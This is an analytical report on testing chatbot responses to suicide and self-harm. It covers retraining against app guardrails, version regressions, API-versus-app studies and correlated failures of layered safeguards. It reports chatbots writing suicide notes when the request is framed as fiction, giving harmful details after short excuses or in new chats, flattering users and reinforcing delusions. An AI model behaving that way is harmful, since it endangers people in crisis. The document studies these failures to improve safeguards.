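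OpenAI's results offer a similar hint. When OpenAI retrained its default model for sensitive conversations in October 2025, scores rose in 12 of 13 test categories, including some unrelated to mental health, such as nonviolent illicit requests (from 72% to 80%). But OpenAI may have trained the model on those topics too.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more reason for optimism. In the study, AI agents devised training methods for ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents had public benchmarks to improve against, and a benchmark for good responses to someone in crisis is much harder to build.

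Lindsey is more pessimistic. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, partly to predict how training will affect them. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey's account is compatible with the successes because Lindsey was describing what often happens, while Kutasov and colleagues tried many data sets and highlighted the ones that worked best. The Kutasov team's obvious first attempt, training on thousands of near-copies, had also generalized badly. They also found that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A user who gives a chatbot a new name and personality might weaken its crisis training in a similar way, but the experiment did not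 test this.

Retraining can produce uneven results, as Opus 4.5 shows. Anthropic has applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every model since Opus 4.5. That model scored 0% on the blackmail tests and others like them, but it corrected only 10% of the conversations in the sycophancy prefill test.

### Gains lost between versions

Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. But they chose training tasks that rewarded harmless behavior, so the result does not show that the gains would survive training that rewards users' approval, as GPT-4o's training did in April 2025.

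When developers release a new version of a model, they usually have to produce the right crisis behavior again in a model with different weights, while also training it for many other purposes. An external guardrail such as a crisis banner can stay the same when the model changes.

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that GPT-5 did worse on the group's tests than GPT-4o, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. The group judged 63 of GPT-5's 120 responses harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's. Futurism reported that GPT-5 agreed, for example, to write a fictional suicide note, which GPT-4o had refused to do.

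*Beyond Simulations* describes a later test in which Slingshot AI used the Center's prompts to compare its own chatbot, Ash, with three versions of GPT-5. The test used ten prompts each on self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and substance use. The researchers sent every prompt to each model 100 times, each time followed by a short excuse for asking, and a language model judged whether the replies were potentially harmful.

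| Share of harmful replies | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm and suicide | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Self-harm and suicide, after the excuse | 13% | 54% | 23% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Substance use | 31% | 54% | 45% |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 in every row, and GPT-5.2 recovered only part of the difference. Ash gave harmful replies to 0.4% of the original self-harm and suicide prompts. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel was not surprised by Ash's advantage, because a model trained to detect distress should outperform one trained to do everything (Insel, in *Chatbot Safety*). Specialized training might explain the gap between Ash and GPT-5, but not the decline from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

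Slingshot AI, which competes with OpenAI for people seeking emotional support, chose the judge. Judges can differ a lot. The Center had found more than half of GPT-5's responses harmful, while Slingshot's judge rated 12–31% harmful, depending on the topic. This matters less when comparing versions of GPT-5, since the same judge graded all of them.

The small number of prompts is a more serious weakness. Sending each one 100 times gives a precise estimate of how a model responds to those ten prompts, but little evidence about how it responds to others. If a model switched from always safe to always harmful on three of the ten, its rate of harmful responses would rise by 30 percentage points, almost the whole increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

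The researchers also left each model at its default reasoning setting, so some of the difference may come from how much the models reasoned before answering. They used OpenAI's API, so the GPT-5 they tested was not necessarily the version that OpenAI had retrained for ChatGPT in October 2025. The results are therefore better evidence that versions vary than that GPT-5.1 lost the gains from that retraining.

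In the same study's test of plainly unsafe requests, all the models scored close to 100%, so a company that relied only on such tests would have missed the decline.

OpenAI's own results include a similar reversal, the fall in its self-harm score between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When a user refuses help

In the broadest independent comparison of recent chatbot versions, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (September 2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then turned down each suggestion to contact another person or service, up to ten times, before changing the subject to medieval history.

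Every chatbot recommended outside help, and 99.7% of conversations included that recommendation in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely once the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten.

The researchers tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots. In all five, the newer version was quicker to stop making referrals. The table shows the older version's result first.

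| Chatbot versions | Replies after a refusal that urged outside help | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | 89.5%, 82.6% | 97.4%, 97.0% | 78.7%, 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna | 94.5%, 78.1% | 97.0%, 99.2% | 89.3%, 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.9%, 99.6% | 2.0%, 5.1% | 99.3%, 96.7% |
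| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20.4%, 12.2% | 97.2%, 99.4% | 36.7%, 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.0%, 2.6% | 90.7%, 100% | 58.7%, 76.0% |

The newer versions are not obviously worse. Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be, and people who have already rejected a hotline may find further referrals frustrating. The newer Claude models dropped the referral but kept asking whether the user was safe, and Opus 5.5 returned to that question after the change of subject more often than Opus 5. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral but almost never asked about safety.

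Other results are more worrying. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could encourage dependence. GPT-6 Sol advised users to keep dangerous items out of reach in 65% of its replies after a refusal, down from 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 2% of the replies that urged users to seek help asked what was stopping them, although asking might help more than giving another phone number.

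The simulated user took its refusals from the same script, in the same order, in every conversation. Real people might soften their refusals, explain them or change their minds, so real conversations could go differently. The researchers also tested the models without system prompts. Their data can't show why newer versions persisted less. But the first replies were nearly identical and the later ones differed widely, as one would expect if developers had trained and tested their models mainly on the moment when a user first mentions suicide.

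## Tests of the bare model against the finished app

Nepal and colleagues tested chatbots without system prompts, so their results describe how the models behave by default. Most people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis use an app, where the company has added instructions and other safeguards. Researchers can estimate the effect of these additions by sending the same messages through the app and through the company's application programming interface (API). Messages sent through the API usually reach the model without the app's system prompt, filters or banners. If the app responds better, something in the product is probably the reason.

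### Suicide-related questions by both routes

In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout through both APIs and consumer apps (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). They used 30 questions, which ranged from suicide statistics to pleas for help to questions about lethality. Thirteen clinicians had already rated how dangerous it would be to answer each one directly. The researchers sent every question to every model 100 times by each route, which gave 30,000 replies.

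GPT-4o mini then rated whether each reply answered the question directly, without information about which model wrote it or whether it came from the API or the app. Its ratings matched those of human coders on 96.3% of a sample of 300 replies. Overall, 77.4% of API replies and 62.2% of app replies were direct. The table, calculated from the study's results for each question, shows the two most dangerous groups of questions.

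| Direct answers | Very high risk, API | Very high risk, app | High risk, API | High risk, app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.2% | 5.8% | 61.4% | 40.6% |
| Claude | 48.2% | 0% | 95.4% | 60.6% |
| Grok | 43.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% | 17.6% |
| Gemini | 15.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 85.2% |
| Llama | 16.7% | 0.2% | 80.0% | 37.8% |

Three of the six very-high-risk questions were explicit requests for help in making an attempt succeed. The models answered none of these directly through the API, so their training was enough without the apps' additions. The other three were requests for technical facts about lethality, which the models answered directly 50% of the time through the API and 9% of the time in the apps. The apps' additions therefore seem to matter most when a dangerous request resembles an ordinary factual question.

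The apps' direct answers to high-risk and very-high-risk questions were also more likely to mention a crisis resource or mental health professional (73.9%, compared with 64.4% for the API). Because the apps gave fewer direct answers as well, 351 of their 5,500 replies were direct answers without a referral, compared with 977 of 5,500 from the API. The study did not report how often refusals included a referral, so the number of replies that offered neither an answer nor a referral is unknown.

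### Where the app did worse

ChatGPT answered a very-high-risk question directly once in 600 attempts through the API, but 35 times in the app. Gemini gave more direct answers to the high-risk questions in its app than through its API. Cantor and colleagues found that default filtering in Gemini's API did not explain its unusual results.

Grok's app failed in the opposite direction. When the message said the user was having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok answered directly in all 100 API runs and in none of the 100 app runs. Across the four questions that asked for advice or support, the share of direct answers from all five chatbots fell from 99.7% in the API to 86% in the apps, and Grok accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the drop. People who ask such questions usually need a direct answer. Grok's app would look like one of the safest if the apps were judged only by how rarely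 they answered directly.

Some indirect answers have causes other than safeguards. Two of the study's examples came from chatbots that had searched the web and reported finding nothing useful.

### Whether both routes used the same model

Nobody outside the companies can confirm that the apps and the API ran the same models, even though the model names matched. Cantor and colleagues tested both over the same three days, which reduced the chance of an update between tests. They also checked some Claude replies from Amazon's cloud service against Anthropic's own API. But companies often update their apps without notice, and an app may use different text-generation settings.

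Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, controlled more of these differences. They opened a fresh browser for every trial, turned off memory and, where they could, web search, and sent each question to the API and the app within seconds of each other. They could not verify that both ran identical models. Across nine benchmarks and seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app.

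Most of those benchmarks tested subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, which crisis safeguards are unlikely to affect. Some of the gap on suicide-related questions could therefore come from other differences between an app and an API. But the general gap was only three or four points, compared with 20 and 32 points on the two most dangerous groups of questions, so the product's safety measures probably explain much of those larger gaps.

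The app can also weaken good behavior. One benchmark presented each personal conflict in two versions, with the moral roles reversed, and counted a model as sycophantic if it sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better through the API than in the app, and one version of Gemini scored 19 points better. API tests would therefore have overstated how much training Haiku 4.5 to push back helped app users.

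### Why before-and-after figures do not separate the causes

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT's undesired responses about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65% in real use. It observed the fall while rolling out "additional safeguards and the improved model" together. In the same period it expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations from other models and added break reminders.

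A 65% fall leaves 35% of the original failures. Retraining could have removed half of the original failures and the safeguards 30% of the rest, since 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Or retraining could have removed 30% and the safeguards half of the rest. Both would produce the same 65% fall, but they would justify very different decisions about what to work on next.

The estimate counted undesired replies, so showing a banner next to a bad reply would not have improved the estimate. Among the safeguards OpenAI listed, rerouting is the most likely to have contributed. But rerouting helps only because another model gives a better answer, and from October 3 that model was usually the retrained one, so some of the benefit depended on both rerouting and retraining.

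OpenAI attributed two other estimated falls, 65% for psychosis, mania and similar problems and 80% for emotional reliance, to the model update alone. But it did not describe a comparison that held the other safeguards fixed, so these figures may also include the effects of those safeguards.

Anthropic's 2025 crisis tests left out Claude's system prompt, so they do not measure what someone using the app would have experienced. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, updates to the app's prompt do not apply to the API. A company that builds a product on Claude has to write its own instructions. Similarly, *Beyond Simulations* notes that its comparison of Ash with GPT-5 does not isolate the effect of either company's product safeguards.

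By July 2026 Anthropic was reporting both conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives these shares of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm in which the model responded appropriately throughout:

| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude's consumer app, with system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
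| Sonnet 5 | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |

The prompt made a large difference and increased over-refusal only slightly. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of harmless single messages on these subjects without the prompt and 0.45% with it. Fable 5 had the lowest score without the prompt and the highest with it. Anthropic (2026) had addressed Fable 5's worse answers about suicide and self-harm largely through the prompt, leaving changes in training to later releases.

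These app figures do not describe the whole product because Anthropic left out the real-time monitoring it uses in production. It also averaged the API scores over runs with and without reasoning, while the app scores for Opus 5 all used reasoning, so the prompt may not account for all of the improvement.

### What testing the product can find

Some failures appear only when testers use an app as its users do. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude's website and mobile app in January and February 2026. Its testers created accounts representing users aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic restricts Claude to adults. They tried free and paid accounts, with memory and web search on and off.

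Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes Claude's crisis responses within a single chat as strong and consistent. When a tester described symptoms of serious psychosis and refused help, Claude did not change the subject, and the app offered a way to call or text 988 without leaving the chat. Claude also used earlier signs of distress to interpret later questions that seemed innocent.

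Claude refused to give information about harmful substances to testers who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, but it often gave detailed answers when they asked again in a new chat. Turning on the memory feature did not reliably prevent this. A test of isolated messages would probably miss the problem, because the second question can look harmless to a grader who hasn't seen the first chat.

Testers also found that age checks appeared inconsistently. Users could edit the profile where Claude stored details about them, so a teenager could delete their age and get less restricted answers. Neither problem would show up in an API test, which has no profile to edit.

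Other failures would have been visible in single messages. Claude wrote a realistic suicide note when a tester said it was for a story. When another tester asked how to hide scars, Claude gave detailed advice before asking whether they came from self-harm. Common Sense Media uses the term "warning plus instructions" for responses that give a caution and then advice that undermines it.

In its assessment, Common Sense Media observed the memory gap and the fictional framing problem across several testers and conditions, but it published no failure rates. It also could not determine whether a failure came from the model, the prompt or the memory feature, which Anthropic would need to know to choose a fix.

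### A four-way comparison

A cleaner experiment would test an old model and a retrained one, each with and without the same guardrails, on the same long conversations. Some of these should continue across several chats, and some should be harmless so that researchers can count unnecessary referrals and blocks as well as missed dangers.

Keeping the conversations the same is hard because a user's next message depends on the last reply. Researchers could replay a fixed history and grade only the next reply, as Moore and colleagues did, or use a simulated user who responds to the model. A simulated user is more realistic, but the four conversations could become different. Clinicians should grade everything the user would have seen, including banners and blocked replies, without knowing which combination produced it.

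The experiment need not be too large to run. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) describes a test of 18 chatbot APIs with and without one safeguard, a system prompt about protecting teenagers, in 32,555 simulated conversations. But outsiders cannot switch a company's other guardrails on and off. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the apps' system prompts to the API, the average gap in accuracy, counting gaps in either direction, hardly changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The companies would have to run the experiment themselves or give outside researchers control of the guardrails.

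Suppose, with **invented numbers**, that researchers run 1,000 dangerous conversations. The old model without guardrails fails in 400. Adding guardrails to the old model reduces this to 240, and retraining without guardrails reduces it to 200. These three results still leave several possibilities for the fourth combination:

| Invented example: how the two fixes relate | Failures with both fixes | Failures the guardrails prevent in the new model |
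| --- | --- | --- |
| They prevent failures in entirely different conversations | 40 | 160 |
| They work independently | 120 | 80 |
| The guardrails help only where retraining already does | 200 | 0 |

In the first case, the benefits add up, because retraining prevents 200 failures and the guardrails another 160. In the last, the benefits overlap completely, so the guardrails do nothing for the new model on these conversations, even though they clearly helped the old one. If the company published only the overall fall from 400 to 120, or 70%, readers could not tell how much either fix contributed. Sample size also matters, because with 50 conversations instead of 1,000, the second and third cases would differ by only four failures.

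Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are a rough version of this experiment, with the system prompt as the only guardrail. The newer model alone reduced the failure rate from 39% to 31%, the prompt alone reduced it to 15%, and the two together reduced it to 10%. The combined rate would have been about 12% if the two worked independently, 15% if the prompt already prevented every failure that the newer model did, and 7% if they prevented entirely different failures. The margins of error are too wide to tell which of these is right, but the prompt clearly helped more than the newer model.

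*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the ChatGPT app. For each combination, another language model played a suggestible user in 14 conversations of 20 exchanges each. Research assistants scored every reply for harmful behavior, such as reinforcing delusions, and gave more weight to severe cases. GPT-4o averaged 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in the app, while GPT-5 averaged 2.0 and 2.3. The app made GPT-4o much less harmful but made no clear difference to GPT-5, which resembles the case where guardrails and retraining overlap.

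The sample was small, and the app may have given some GPT-4o users answers from GPT-5. OpenAI had begun routing sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o shortly before the tests, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this router was active in the API. If the router switched some of the test conversations, part of the app's apparent benefit came from the newer model. Such a router will overlap with retraining, because it has no effect once every user already has the better model.

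## Why layered safeguards can fail together

Different safeguards can miss the same failures, just as they can fix the same ones. If a classifier and a model both fail to recognize an indirect plea for help, the user is no better protected than with only one of them.

### Reason's Swiss cheese model

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared the safeguards in a hospital or power plant to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice represent its weaknesses, and they keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because another slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment.

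Reason attributed the holes to two causes. Active failures are mistakes and rule violations by people working directly with the system. At Chernobyl, for example, operators switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers and managers and can lie dormant for years. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

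Reason had some data to support his emphasis on latent conditions. His 1990 paper, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, cited an analysis of 180 incidents at nuclear plants. Operators had initiated only about 8% of the 387 root causes, and most of the causes lay in maintenance or management decisions. Reason also warned that elaborate defenses make a system opaque to the people who run it. The people running a chatbot, for example, may not notice that its classifier missed a crisis if the model handled it well.

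Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, review two decades of criticism of the Swiss cheese model. The engineer Nancy Leveson objects that it assumes barriers are independent and that their holes line up partly by chance. The safety researchers Hollnagel and Dekker object that it shows causes leading in a straight line to an accident, while in real organizations causes and effects influence each other. Others find it too general to help an investigator identify the slices and holes in a particular system. Reason conceded that no experiment could refute the model, but said it was never meant to be scientific in that sense. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it because it gives people with different expertise a shared picture and directs attention to senior decision-makers as well as front-line staff.

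Leveson's objection applies more to the Swiss cheese image than to Reason's text. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, describes the holes as opening and closing at random. Random holes in separate slices would rarely line up, but a latent condition, such as a bad design or an unrealistic schedule, can open holes in several slices at once.

A single event can disable several safeguards at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1961 accident in which an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the breakup of the aircraft made two more useless, and the last one held. The paper uses the accident to argue against relying on a handful of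 layers. The accident also shows that the number of layers can be misleading, because three of the four failed together.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of crises. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of crises. If their misses tend to coincide, the joint rate is higher. With miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of *r* between the misses, the formula is:

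joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When both miss rates are 10%, the square root equals 0.09, which gives these results:

| Correlation (*r*) | Crises that both safeguards miss | Share of one safeguard's misses that the other also misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time both fail more than five times as often as they would if they were independent. The second safeguard is still worth having because it cuts failures from 10% to 5.5%, and it would add nothing only if the correlation were 1.

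Misses can correlate even if the safeguards have no connection to each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains this with a model by Eckhardt and Lee, in which some cases are harder than others for every safeguard. Suppose 80% of crisis messages are direct and each of two safeguards misses 2.5% of them, while the other 20% are indirect and each misses 40%. Each safeguard then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss 3.25% of all messages, so the correlation between their misses is 0.25.

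In this example, 98% of the joint misses are indirect messages. A company that tested only direct messages would find a joint miss rate of about 0.06% and greatly overestimate how well the two safeguards work together. This is a good reason to distrust results from test sets like Verily's, which consisted mostly of explicit crisis messages and easy harmless ones.

The correlation can also be negative if each safeguard works well on the cases where the other often fails. The two safeguards then fail together less often than independent ones would. Ghanem notes that Littlewood and Miller showed this was possible in principle for programs that developers deliberately wrote using different methods.

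### Evidence from software and AI alignment

Leveson had helped test the assumption of independence long before criticizing Reason's model. In the 1980s some engineers proposed having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each result. This makes a system much more reliable only if the versions rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 test cases. They then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

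Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. Yet on some inputs, as many as eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, the chance of this happening even once in a million tests would have been less than one in a billion.

The students worked separately, but on a questionnaire they gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. Knight and Leveson think people tend to make the same mistakes on difficult problems, for example in handling boundary conditions. Supporters of the voting method criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that some of them described it inaccurately. Ghanem cites two 2026 studies that repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found that programs often failed together.

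Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can establish that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. But crisis safeguards fail often enough for companies to measure the correlation between failures, provided that clinicians label enough real cases.

Direct evidence on AI safeguards is recent. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how safeguards around language models fail and could not show that any pair failed independently.

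Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to seven techniques meant to prevent AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. They point out that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. They then judge which of seven conditions could defeat each technique. Three easily adopted techniques train a model on feedback from people, another AI or a weaker supervisor. These three share almost all their weaknesses, which Dung and Mai attribute to their common training process. Six of the seven could fail if the model generalized from its training in dangerous ways.

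Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by argument and call them exploratory. Two techniques with the same weakness might still fail in different cases, so a list of shared weaknesses does not show how strongly their failures are correlated. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other safeguards that act outside training, but they consider these safeguards promising additions because they work so differently from training techniques. For crisis failures, this supports combining retraining with external guardrails instead of relying on several kinds of retraining.

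### What crisis safeguards have in common

Indirect language is difficult for both classifiers and models. ROOST's classifier did worse on indirect and coded messages, and OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might play along with a sleepless user who felt invincible. The two safeguards do not always fail on the same messages, however. Ash's model correctly interpreted a user's private code of symbols when its classifier did not.

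Fictional framing gives every safeguard that reads the conversation the same innocent explanation. Transluce found that newer models still sometimes struggled with fiction and roleplay about suicide. Other excuses can have a similar effect. In *Beyond Simulations*, a short excuse raised the share of harmful replies about self-harm and suicide for six of the seven models tested, including from 0.4% to 10% for Ash and from 13% to 58% for Kimi K2. *Beyond Simulations* tested the models without classifiers, so these results don't show that an excuse gets past both a model and a classifier. But a classifier that reads the whole conversation sees the same excuse as the model, and one that reads only the newest message may see only the excuse.

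OpenAI's warning about ChatGPT and the *LongGuard* tests of classifiers suggest that long conversations can also weaken both kinds of safeguard for the same users.

A shared definition of risk is harder to compensate for. If a company uses one definition to train its model, build its classifier and grade its tests, anything the definition leaves out can pass through every layer, and the tests won't reveal the problem. Ghanem makes the same point about software, where an error in the specification passes every check that compares a program with it. Ash's classifier looks for suicidal thoughts and self-injury, and so did the audit of Ash's conversations. The researchers say that an audit for delusions, mania, substance use or disordered eating would need its own instructions and validation by clinicians.

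One company usually decides how cautious every safeguard is. If its managers worry that the chatbot refuses too often, they can loosen the classifier and train the model to be less cautious at the same time. If this raises each safeguard's miss rate from 10% to 15%, the share of crises that both miss more than doubles, from 1% to 2.25%, even if their misses remain independent.

Reason's 1990 paper explains why such decisions tend to favor the product over safety. Managers get quick, clear feedback about production, but feedback about safety is intermittent and often convincing only after a serious accident. Chatbot companies face a similar imbalance. Complaints about the first withdrawal of GPT-4o reached OpenAI within a day, while the Raine family sued more than four months after Adam's death.

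The Raine family alleges that neither the model nor the moderation system was set up to end a conversation about self-harm. If the family is right, a single preference for keeping users talking may have weakened both safeguards, and that preference could be a latent condition of this kind.

Additional safeguards can also affect developers' decisions. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) agrees with the sociologist Charles Perrow that redundancy makes systems more complex and encourages risk-taking, though it rejects the idea that redundancy is the only way to engineer safety. For instance, a chatbot developer might release a model with weaker crisis responses because it expects a classifier to catch the worst ones.

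### Which layers share the fewest weaknesses

Ghanem lists six things that two automated checks can share: training data, model family, training procedure and vendor, tools and instructions, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Using different vendors removes only some of this overlap, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. The table applies this reasoning to safeguards that a developer could add to a chatbot's model. Its entries are judgments about likely overlap, since no published study appears to have measured the overlap in crisis conversations.

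| Added safeguard | What it shares with the model | What makes it different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of the model that reviews replies | Almost everything | Different instructions |
| The company's own classifier | The conversation, the definition of risk and the company's priorities | Different weights and a narrower task |
| An outside developer's classifier | The conversation and probably some training data | Its own definition of risk and its own examples |
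| A text search for a crisis number in the reply | Only the reply | It looks for exact characters |
| A time limit | The company that sets it | It ignores what anyone writes |
| A crisis link that is always visible | The company that designs it | The user decides when to use it |

A safeguard whose misses are independent of the model's can still add little if it misses most crises. If the model misses 10% of crises, an independent safeguard that misses 95% reduces the share missed by both only to 9.5%. A classifier that misses 10% reduces it to 5.5%, even if its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the model's. Developers should therefore compare safeguards by how many of the model's failures each one catches, which depends on both its overall miss rate and its independence from the model.

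Several safeguards can also depend on a single detector, which makes them one layer for detecting a crisis. If one classifier triggers the banner, the router, the alert to a parent and the human review, a message it misses gets none of them. Reviewers can correct the classifier's false alarms, but they never see the messages it missed.

The most useful safeguard to add to a retrained model is probably a strong classifier built by an outside group from its own definitions and examples. A permanent crisis link would cover some of the remaining cases because it needs no detection, though it helps only people who are willing to use it.

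### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

The audit in *Beyond Simulations* gives rare evidence of how two crisis safeguards, Ash's model and the separate classifier behind its banner, work together in real use. The researchers sampled conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. When the judge flagged a conversation that Ash's classifier had not, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement.

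| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Suspected cases, according to the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Suspected cases the classifier had flagged | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Suspected cases sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Real cases the classifier had missed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Missed cases in which the model gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

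The classifier flagged 57% of the suspected cases, but this is not its recall, because psychologists found no suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 264 of the 344 conversations it had not flagged. It missed 80 real cases. The model, as the second layer, gave crisis resources in 77 of those conversations, which would otherwise have contained none.

The remaining failure rate depends on the denominator. The researchers report 3 failures in 800, or 0.38%. But the classifier had flagged 456 of the 800, and another 264 were false alarms by the judge. The remaining 80 were real cases that the classifier missed, and the model also failed in 3 of them, or 3.75%.

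We cannot tell from that 3.75% whether the two layers fail independently. We also need to know how often the model failed to give resources in cases that the classifier caught, which the researchers did not report. Suppose all 456 conversations the classifier flagged were real cases. The table shows three possibilities, using **invented numbers** for the model's misses.

| Invented example: the model's misses among the 456 | Miss rate | What it would mean |
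| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.4% | The model does much worse where the classifier fails, so their failures are correlated |
| 17 | 3.7% | The model does equally well in both groups, so the failures are independent |
| 46 | 10.1% | The model does better where the classifier fails, so the two complement each other |

All three are consistent with the 3 failures in 80. In the first example, the two layers would fail together about four times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

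Counting the model's misses in the flagged conversations would still not give a clean test, because when the classifier confirms a risk, Ash enters a "risk mitigation mode" for up to five turns, with closer monitoring of the model's output. Replaying the flagged conversations through the model with that mode turned off would avoid this problem. Clinicians would also have to review the 456 flagged conversations to remove the classifier's false alarms, since nobody did this for the audit.

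The audit may also have overlooked cases that the judge, the classifier and the model all missed, since all three are language-based systems working from the same conversations. To check, clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the judge's or the classifier's results. They found six real cases. The judge had flagged all six, and the model had given crisis resources in each.

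Six successes out of six are reassuring, but they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. The researchers calculate that at most 0.5% of all conversations contained a case that went without crisis resources. That limit would allow 100 such conversations in a sample of 20,000, of which the random check suggests only about 200 contained a real case.

The researchers also changed the rule for sending conversations to psychologists. In September, they sent any conversation that the judge flagged in at least one of its four readings. This produced more false alarms than the reviewers could handle, so the December rule required three flags. The drop from three failures to none is therefore weak evidence that Ash improved. The stricter rule probably missed few failures, though, since none of the three in September came from the 318 conversations that the judge had flagged only once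 or twice.

Slingshot AI has a commercial interest in these results. It employs most of the authors and has helped fund another's research. Outsiders cannot check the labels because the conversations are private. Users who agreed to share their data may also differ from those who refused, for example in how much they trust Ash or how distressed they are.

Whether a chatbot gives crisis resources is also a narrow measure of success. In one of the three recorded failures, all of which involved self-injury, Ash calmed a user who wanted to self-harm, and the user later reported that the urge had gone away. The audit counted this as a failure because Ash had not mentioned a crisis service, although the user had received crisis resources a week earlier. If Ash had mentioned a crisis service and then agreed that the user's life was hopeless, the audit would have counted the conversation as a success.

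## The dispute over bolted-on safeguards and defense in depth

An audit that counts crisis referrals, as Slingshot AI's did, leaves out most of what a chatbot wrote before anyone was in danger. Critics of the chatbot companies think those earlier messages do much of the harm. These critics see banners and classifiers as bolted onto a product whose basic behavior is the problem, while developers see them as layers that back up an imperfect model.

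### The critics' argument

Broken into steps, the argument is:

1. The harm comes from dispositions, such as validating whatever the user says and encouraging attachment.
2. Guardrails act only once a system has detected a crisis.
3. The dispositions do their damage before that, and in conversations that no system ever flags.
4. Guardrails therefore leave the cause of the harm in place.

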